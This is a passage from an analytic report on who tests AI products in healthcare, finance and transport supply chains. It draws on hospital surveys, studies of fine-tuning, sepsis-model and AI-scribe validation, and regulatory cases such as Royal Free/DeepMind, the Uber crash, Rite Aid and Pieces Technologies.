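Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers to compare testing habits with the adoption of generative AI. They counted how many of three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital did for most or all of its predictive models. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% did all three, 21% did one or two, and 33% did none. Their totals are slightly lower than Chang's, possibly because their sample included hospitals whose models ran outside the records software.

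Hospitals that did all three evaluations were less likely to be using generative AI already (40%) than hospitals that did only one kind (61%). Another 40% of the first group and 18% of the second planned to start within a year. Based on these figures, about 53% of the hospitals that used both generative and predictive AI did not do all three evaluations for most of their predictive models. These hospitals were adding a technology that is harder to test before they had a full routine for testing the older one.

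Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Part of that increase comes from a broader question, since the 2024 figure covered only AI built into the records software. Use of built-in AI still nearly doubled, to 61%.

Hospitals using generative AI are also more likely to have some from specialist vendors. Of these hospitals, 85% had some from an outside developer other than their records company, compared with 68% for predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on local evaluation, so the latest rates are from 2024. Those rates predate most of this growth and cover only predictive models.

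### What large health systems measure

A smaller survey gives some idea of what evaluation involves at well-resourced organisations. Poon, Lemak and colleagues surveyed members of the Scottsdale Institute, a group of American non-profit health systems, in autumn 2024 (*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 2025). Of 67 systems, 43 responded, and nearly all had annual revenue above $1 billion.

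The systems most often measured whether staff used a tool, and 74% always measured this. Only 17% always measured a tool's effect on differences in health between groups of patients, and 20% never did. In the hospital survey of the same year, 57% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for bias. The two questions differ, and "always" is a demanding standard. But if only a sixth of large, well-funded systems routinely measure effects on different groups, many of the bias evaluations that hospitals report may be limited, for example to a single comparison of error rates.

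Reported success was also modest. In radiology, 90% of the systems had deployed AI in at least some areas, but only 19% of those working on AI for diagnosis reported a high degree of success. Immature AI tools were among the top two barriers for 77% of systems, while a lack of in-house expertise or technology was for just 14%. Large systems apparently think vendors should develop and test their products more before delivering them. Small hospitals might well answer differently.

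### What British financial firms know about their suppliers' models

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed British financial firms about AI four times. In 2024, third parties supplied a third of AI uses, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. This lack of understanding seemed worst at firms that relied on outside suppliers, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* puts that year's sample at 118 firms.

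In the 2026 round, the regulators asked more directly about bought-in systems. Ifeng's *Three concerns about AI trading* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety or security (the Chinese term can mean either). If the same firms answered both questions, at least 57% relied mainly on assurances about systems they didn't understand in depth.

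The 24% can't be compared with the 46% from two years earlier, because the earlier figure covered all of a firm's AI, including what it had built. Although only about 100 firms completed the 2026 questionnaire, the 81% is the most informative figure in these surveys on who tests. A supplier can easily give an assurance. Like the device company in the stroke example, a bank that accepts one without seeing the test records can't tell whether anyone ran the test.

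Suppliers' own accounts would help show their part in evaluation. The Cambridge survey of AI in finance questioned vendors, but the answers described earlier don't show how many vendors give clients their test results or how many clients ask for them.

### How far to trust the answers

Self-reports can overstate testing even when everyone answers honestly. The hospital survey's question covers evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system". Read strictly, that excludes a hospital that has only read the vendor's validation report, but a busy respondent there may still answer yes. A rural hospital can also answer yes if its parent system tested the model at a large city hospital, with different scanners and patients. The question doesn't cover who ran the test, how many patients it included, whether it came before or after the model went live, or what the hospital did if the results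 were poor.

Some answers may not come from individual hospitals. Among for-profit hospitals, the same share reported evaluating models for accuracy as for bias, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. In every other group in the table, bias evaluation was less common than accuracy evaluation. The most likely explanation is that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the survey contains fewer separate judgments than the number of hospitals suggests. Everson's finding that most hospitals did either all three kinds of evaluation or none could reflect real differences in competence, but some respondents could also have given the same answer to all three questions without considering each one.

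Respondents may not know about every model, because a radiology department can buy software that the chief information officer rarely thinks about. The questions on use in 2023 and 2024 also covered only models that show their output in the records software or in an app opened from it. The stroke-triage product, which reorders a list in the radiologists' own software, might not have counted.

In the broader 2025 questionnaire, 55% of hospitals reported using AI to help interpret medical images, and 73% of those got it entirely from sources other than their records company. The published testing rates may therefore leave out many of the products that specialist vendors sell.

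The survey's response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Hospitals that replied were more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals overall. In 2024, 76% of those answering the question used it, which Chang and colleagues' weighting reduces to a national estimate of 71%. The weights adjust for characteristics such as size, ownership and region, but they can't adjust for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no testing to report. If the hospitals that didn't reply used models as often as those that did, but tested them only as often as independent hospitals do, the share evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy would be about 56% instead of 71%.

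The hospital surveys measure two of the six safety tasks, local validation and monitoring, with all these weaknesses. None of the surveys described here measures how often laboratories test base models for their customers' intended uses, how often vendors validate the adapted model, how often buyers and suppliers report incidents to each other, or whether anyone tests how staff work with a model. The large health systems came closest to this last task by tracking how much staff used each tool, but heavy use could mean either that the tool is helpful or that staff trust it too much.

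## Tests of whether a vendor's results hold for the buyer

Most British financial firms in the 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. That would be reasonable if test results from one company in the chain also held for the next. Researchers have checked this by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, and vendors' reported results with what hospitals found after installing the product.

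### Explanations that pass through several companies

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when companies pass on explanations of their models. In its example, an employer must explain why its hiring tool gave an applicant a low score. The tool uses other companies' services to process résumés and recommendation letters. The employer can examine its own model but not the other companies' models, so it has to combine its own explanation with the ones they supply.

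An explanation here estimates how much the score would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. Software produces it by altering the input many times and fitting a straight line to the results, so it always contains some error. The employer combines two explanations by multiplying them. If the supplier overstates an effect by 10% and the employer overstates its own model's response by 10%, the combined figure is 21% too high.

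Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on this error. For d models in a row, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most:

C₃^(d−1) · e + C₄ · (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here e is the error in the first company's explanation, and C₃ and C₄ depend on the models and on the noise each company adds. If C₃ is 2 and both C₄ and e are 1, the limit is 3 for two models and 15 for four. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C₃ is above 1.

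They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, varying the length of the chain and the number of suppliers behind each model. They compared the combined explanations with ones made by someone who could query the whole system. The two became less alike as the chain got longer or each model had more suppliers. The combined explanations also led people to make bigger changes than necessary to overturn a decision. The models had no real task, so the simulations can't show how misleading the combined explanations would be in practice.

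A company can avoid the problem by testing the finished system end to end. Hopkins and colleagues assume that few companies would, because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. Running that many for every job applicant would be burdensome, but it is practical for an occasional audit. The device company in the stroke example could alter parts of a scan and see how the final ranking changes, without relying on the vendor's account of its model.

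### What fine-tuning can't put right

In their second study, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a company that fine-tunes a model can avoid the effects of choices made by the company that trained it. They had models classify birds as land birds or water birds using Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs that show both kinds against land or water backgrounds. They considered it unfair to treat photographs differently because of their background, much as it would be unfair to treat job applicants differently because of their sex.

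Researchers trained base models under one of three fairness rules, such as equal rates of "water bird" answers for both photo backgrounds, and varied how strongly the rule applied. They then fine-tuned each model on separate photographs, again with a fairness rule, producing more than 10,000 models in all.

Hopkins and colleagues found that the more strongly they applied a rule to the base model, the less accurate the fine-tuned models were at a given level of fairness. The base model's rule also made more difference than the rule used in fine-tuning. They showed mathematically that fine-tuning can undo the base model's fairness, though this sacrifices some of the other things the second company wants. They used fairness as an example and expect other design choices to have similar effects.

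These results probably exaggerate the restriction for some vendors, because Hopkins and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each model, which combines features that the earlier layers have already learned to detect. A vendor that retrained the whole model might recover more. But if a laboratory's model had learned to ignore faint detail in images, the stroke vendor might not be able to retrain it to find small bleeds. The vendor should therefore try several base models on brain scans before committing to one, because a laboratory's general scores won't show whether its model has this problem.

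### Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that the laboratory has trained into a model and tested, such as refusing dangerous requests. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model easier to misuse. The paper reports the same effect in two small open models after training on maths problems, sentiment classification and computer code.

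The evidence on medical models is mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested medical models and the general models they were built from on high-risk medical questions. Its measure of unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 61.2% for one version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on a medical collection called UltraMedical. It fell from 59.7% to 23.9% for another medical version, Aloe-Beta, a drop the paper attributes to the safety examples in Aloe-Beta's training data.

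However, the two models had different starting points. Aloe-Beta's developers began with a raw version of Llama that had little safety behaviour to lose, and their finished model still behaved unsafely far more often than the other model did at the start (1.6%). Safety examples probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show that they preserve safety behaviour a laboratory has already built in.

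*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found nearly the opposite for the same two model families. UltraMedical improved safety and Aloe reduced it, though the versions and starting models may have differed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, medical fine-tuning lowered one small model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50, and a larger model from the same family lost even more.

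Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and evaluator used. Fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers, which automated evaluators couldn't judge reliably.

A vendor therefore can't predict whether its fine-tuning has made a model more or less safe, even from the laboratory's results for the original model. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes software for measuring and repairing safety losses from fine-tuning, argues that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to check. A medical chatbot built on the same base model as the stroke product would badly need this test. The stroke product needs it less because it only reorders a list and never has to refuse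 a request.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known check of a vendor's results in a hospital involved a large company, Epic Systems, rather than a startup. Epic supplies records software to about 41% of the American inpatient market. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. It reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

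The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, hadn't received antibiotics in time.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more patients, and it wouldn't change the AUC. The two sides' different definitions of sepsis better explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on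 a billing-code definition of sepsis that he considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

Later studies confirmed the poor result elsewhere. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of the first sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

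At least one of Epic's figures was about right. For its index that identifies patients who are getting worse, Patel and colleagues found a combined AUC of 0.79, against the 0.80 implied by Epic's own results. For its end-of-life index they found 0.76 against 0.89, but two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, and the largest, which covered older adults in general, found 0.82. A buyer couldn't have known from Epic's documents which of these figures would hold.

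Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original's logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis, and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients' data. The first model had used antibiotic orders as an input, which is a weakness because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new model outperformed the old one at every site.

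The hospitals still couldn't have copied one another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At that level of detection, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At the University of Michigan, the study also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became ill in the first hour, before the blood test the model needs was available.

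In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second model at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it locally. They calculated the AUC in two ways from the same data. It was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken only from the last eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis. It was 0.62 when they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one was 6 with the first method and 24 with the second.

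A vendor could honestly report the first figure to a hospital whose nurses would experience something closer to the second. The hospital's own settings also affect performance. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts to spare staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

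### Tests of AI scribes

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are closer to the products this report covers, since startups make many of them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they don't name. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each serious error it reported.

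At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. Many errors involved allergies or medication, and some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. A clinician who was not involved in the study checked 12 of the errors and agreed that all 12 were errors. The scribes had no access to patient records, but a hospital might connect them. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record would have supplied, lowers the share of notes with errors to 24.8%.

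The measured error rate depends heavily on who reviews the notes and what instructions they follow. The same reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors in a sample under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, the share of notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study of its own product, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Fox gives an address at Composo, an AI evaluation company with an interest in showing that such products need evaluating, but the team published its instructions and results so that others can repeat the work.

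Average results may not apply to a particular clinic either. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note, and the other carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting what the patient had said, the first carried over 8 and the second all 10. A clinic where half the patients need an interpreter would learn little about such errors from a vendor's test on English conversations.

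Buyers' own tests are often too small or depend on the vendor. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) reports better scores for AI notes than for clinicians' notes (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), but it compared only 18 pairs of notes, and the AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor calculated how much of each note they had edited, but could supply figures for only 960 individual notes.

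### What to repeat, and when

The table applies this evidence to the stages of a product's life. Matching the evidence to stages involves some judgement, because none of these studies followed one product from the laboratory to the hospital.

| Subject of the test | After fine-tuning | At a new site | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's general abilities | Results help in choosing a model but don't prove that the product works | No need to repeat | Laboratory repeats if the base model changed |
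| Refusals and other safety behaviour | Vendor repeats | Repeat only if the buyer adds its own instructions or training | Vendor repeats |
| Accuracy at the specialist task | Vendor tests the finished product | Buyer checks a local sample | Vendor repeats on a fixed set of cases; buyer rechecks after a major change |
| Alert threshold | Vendor suggests one | Buyer sets its own | Buyer checks again |
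| Effect on staff | Vendor can only simulate it | Buyer tests | Buyer repeats if the alerts change noticeably |

The last column assumes that the vendor tells the buyer about updates, which depends on their contract. An update can make a poor test result out of date as well as a good one. The 2021 result doesn't apply to hospitals that use Epic's second model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

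### Sharing the cost

Repeating every test at every site would waste money. Suppose 20 hospitals buy the stroke product. If each ran its own €150,000 test, they would spend €3 million to reduce an expected loss of €400,000 a year. If the vendor ran that test once and each hospital spent €5,000 on a local check, the total would be €250,000. The vendor's test halves the expected loss, so the local checks would be worth their combined €100,000 if they prevented at least half of the remaining €200,000.

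A small hospital also has too few cases for a precise test. Suppose it sees 30 strokes a year and investigates if the model misses five or more. If the model's detection rate fell from 92% to 85%, the hospital would fail to notice about half the time. The check would still catch a large fault, such as the model being unable to read images from an old scanner, but finding smaller problems takes cases from many hospitals.

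Shared laboratories could test whether a vendor's results hold for a buyer. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" for American health care. These would test models to common standards and share reports on how the models performed for different groups of patients. A laboratory could keep its test cases secret from vendors and show a small hospital how a product had done on the same type of scanner. It couldn't observe the hospital's staff or choose its alert threshold, so the hospital would still have some work to do. The laboratories would also need to be independent, since a large hospital group that develops its own AI would have a conflict of interest in testing a rival's.

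Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI scribes on behalf of many buyers. It gave vendors two simulated consultations and had medical professionals assess the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 products that the agency approved had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine included made-up information, such as treatment suggestions that nobody had mentioned.

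The agency had found these errors but gave them little weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to win approval, so it could score zero for accuracy and still pass. A company's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best version. The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026), but doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

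Shared testing can avoid these faults. Supply Ontario could have set a pass mark for accuracy and run the products itself, and the auditor recommended minimum scores and live demonstrations. But a central test that approves faulty products may do more harm than no test, because buyers who trust it have less reason to run their own.

Shared results also go out of date. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that better generations of scribes had appeared since Ontario's evaluation. A shared laboratory would have to repeat its tests after each important release and state which version it had tested. That may not yet be possible with scribes, because Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three products they tested.

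## Regulators' investigations of failures between partners

Researchers can measure how well a model works after a hospital installs it, but they rarely see what the hospital and the vendor told each other beforehand. Public authorities can often obtain contracts, internal presentations and computer logs. Four of their investigations, one British and three American, each show in some detail how two companies divided a safety task and where it went wrong.

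### Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public hospital group, began working with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on an app called Streams. The app checked patients' test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and sent alerts to clinicians' phones. DeepMind presented AI-powered alerts as a possible later addition, so Streams was fairly ordinary software. But the partners still had to find patient data to test it on, as any hospital and AI vendor must.

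According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the trust signed an agreement on 30 September 2015 that let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. Seven weeks later, DeepMind began using them to test whether the app was clinically safe.

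The partners ran this test so that the hospital could use the app safely, which made it a form of local validation. But on 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the trust failed to comply in at least four ways, including by not adequately telling patients about the test. According to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*, the trust also hadn't shown a valid legal basis for using their records at this stage. The ICO rejected the argument that patients had implicitly consented because the testing was part of their direct care.

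The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to follow the law in future (WiredGov, *Royal Free*, 2017). The trust continued to use the app.

The ruling applied only to the trust because the trust was the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. DeepMind was a "data processor", which acts on the controller's instructions, and the 1998 Act put its duties on controllers. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given processors some duties of their own, so a vendor in DeepMind's position would face more legal risk today. According to IBTimes UK's *Did Google and NHS break UK privacy law?*, the trust said that patients' information had been "in our control at all times", which was meant to reassure patients but also confirmed that the trust was legally responsible.

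DeepMind accepted some blame anyway. Writing for the company, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of the rules on patient data. They also conceded that the 2015 agreement, which the partners replaced in 2016, could have been much more detailed about the project and data handling.

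A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* argues that DeepMind's involvement is largely a distraction, because most of the failings would have been the same if the trust had built and tested the app itself. That seems right about the breach, but DeepMind could have asked for the legal basis for sharing the records before it accepted them, and a more detailed contract might have made both partners write that basis down.

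The hospital in the stroke example would face the same problem if it sent the vendor thousands of scans for a silent trial. The ICO objected to the missing legal basis and the lack of notice, not to testing itself, so a hospital can avoid the problem by establishing a legal basis and notifying patients before the trial begins.

### Uber and Volvo

In the Uber case, the established company was the supplier. Volvo built the car, an XC90, and Uber's Advanced Technologies Group added its own automated driving system. One of these test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*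 (2019).

The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes by itself, including for pedestrians. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car to switch this system off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between two sets of braking commands.

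Uber's software therefore had to do the job of Volvo's system as well as its own. The table compares what happened with what Volvo's system would have done, according to a simulation Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system and the operator | Volvo's system, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Software detects the woman but doesn't recognise a pedestrian | |
| 2.5 | Software is tracking her without predicting her path | Warns the driver |
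| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | Operator looks up from her phone | |
| 0.2 | Software still doesn't brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | |
| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer | |

Uber's software switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them. Uber added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

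In Volvo's simulation, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar result on a test track. There, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

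The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber had removed another layer about five months before the crash, when it cut the people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the remaining operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

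No one assessed the safety of the combined car. Volvo's braking worked and Uber had a technical reason for switching it off, but Uber had no adequate process for checking whether its own software could replace it. Uber also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. The two systems were running together by December 2018, so the obstacles both companies had cited took at most nine months to remove.

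The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, Arizona to vet applications for such tests, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It made no recommendation to Volvo and didn't list the company among the causes. That doesn't clear Volvo, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

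### Rite Aid and its facial recognition vendors

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition technology from two vendors to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The system compared the faces of people in its stores with a database of at least tens of thousands of suspects and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Employees then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

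In a complaint filed in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of its facial recognition technology, before or after introducing it. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications, and Rite Aid didn't ask whether the vendor had tested the product. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring the rate of false matches, and then expanded. When it changed vendors, it again didn't ask for test results.

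The vendors gave some warnings. The first told Rite Aid that photograph quality was "extremely important", and the second described each match in its alerts only as probable. Rite Aid wrote standards for its photographs but often broke them, using blurred or badly lit images from its own cameras. A Rite Aid executive also told a vendor that a photograph added that day had already caused dozens of false alerts. On the FTC's account, both sides knew about false matches, but Rite Aid neither tested accuracy regularly nor required its vendors to do so.

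Rite Aid could have detected many of the errors without access to the model by comparing where each photograph came from with where its alerts occurred. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx added a photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of the photograph's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of these alerts, and all of those were bad matches.

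The product from Rite Aid's first vendor couldn't record whether a match was right. The second vendor's product could, but employees left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome, so Rite Aid couldn't calculate an error rate. Alerts generally didn't include a confidence score either. These were failures to monitor the product and test how staff used it, as well as to validate it locally.

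Rite Aid employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match by the facial recognition system. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched with a photograph of someone they described as white and blonde. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores that used facial recognition were in such areas.

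Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with these allegations. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC began to investigate. The FTC referred to hundreds of stores. In its complaint, it described just over 130 stores as a majority of those using the technology at the time, which suggests a total below 300.

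Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal judge approved the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. It also sets conditions for any other automated system that uses biometric data to watch customers, and for facial recognition after the ban. Rite Aid would have to:

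- test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions close to those in the store and taking account of the employees' role;
- check whether the error rate varies with customers' race, sex, age or disability;
- require vendors by contract to supply all the information it needs to assess the risks;
- train employees to judge matches, and record which ones were wrong;
- stop using the system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

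These conditions cover local validation, staff use and monitoring more fully than most of the general rules for banks, insurers and hospitals. They also give the buyer a reason to insist on contractual access to the vendor's evidence. But they apply only to Rite Aid, which settled when it was already bankrupt, and closed its last stores in October 2025.

The FTC didn't sue or name either vendor. Rite Aid had to tell other companies that had received the photographs to delete them and any algorithms developed from them. A vendor that had used the photographs to improve its product could have lost those improvements.

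### Pieces Technologies and Texas hospitals

In 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton acted against an AI vendor, Pieces Technologies, instead of its customers. The Dallas company, which is backed by health systems, sells software that uses generative AI to draft summaries of hospital patients' care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its clients.

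Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. Healthcare Dive reports that Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and thought they might have deceived hospitals.

A hospital would have found these figures very hard to check. If the rate counts summaries with a critical error, one in 100,000 would mean 54 such summaries among Pieces' 5.4 million. A hospital that reviewed 1,000 summaries would almost certainly find none, and it would still find none about nine times in ten if the true rate were ten times higher. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, it would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no critical errors.

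The hospital would also have to know what Pieces counted as critical. The error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's standard, as it did for the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested, so a buyer can do little with it without knowing the definition and method behind it.

Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the attorney general. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The promise lasts five years, though Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one. Pieces paid no settlement.

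The company "vigorously" denied wrongdoing, stood by its reported hallucination rate and complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court examined the figures, so the settlement doesn't establish how often the software made mistakes, but it shows that an authority was willing to treat a vendor's test results as advertising claims that have to be true. Before then, a hospital that doubted such a figure would mostly have had to rely on what its contract promised.

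Paxton also said that hospitals must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their employees accordingly. He announced no action against the hospitals that had bought this product.

### Who answered, and for what

| Case | Company that answered | Its partner | Safety task at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free | Hospital trust | No ruling against DeepMind | Local validation, done without a proper legal basis | Undertaking |
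| Uber test car | Uber, though the NTSB assigns no blame | No recommendation to Volvo | Assessing the combined system; supervising the operator | Recommendations |
| Rite Aid | Retailer | FTC didn't sue the vendors | Local validation, staff use and monitoring | Five-year ban and conditions for later use |
| Pieces | Vendor | No action announced against the hospitals | Validating the product and reporting the results accurately | Promise to disclose accuracy |

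Which company each authority pursued depended largely on the law it was applying. The ICO looked for the organisation that controlled the data, the FTC for the company that had treated shoppers unfairly, and Texas for whoever had made the doubtful claim. None of them worked out how much of the responsibility belonged to each partner, so the Rite Aid case is not a finding that its vendors had done enough, nor is the Pieces case a finding that the hospitals had.

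Contracts affected these cases less than one might expect. The vendor's disclaimer didn't help Rite Aid. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC stressed that the company had gone ahead despite the disclaimer, treating a clause written to protect the vendor as evidence that the buyer had been careless. A buyer that accepts such a clause should probably see it as a reason to run its own test. DeepMind was better protected, but its protection came from having acted on the trust's instructions rather than from a disclaimer. In the Uber crash, an engineering decision that both companies had accepted mattered more than the contract.

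The regulators in these four investigations also differ in how firmly they established their conclusions. The NTSB's account is the strongest, because it rests on second-by-second logs, video and physical tests. The ICO made a formal finding and asked the trust to sign an undertaking based on it. The FTC quoted Rite Aid's documents at length but never had to prove its allegations in court, and Texas published much less evidence.

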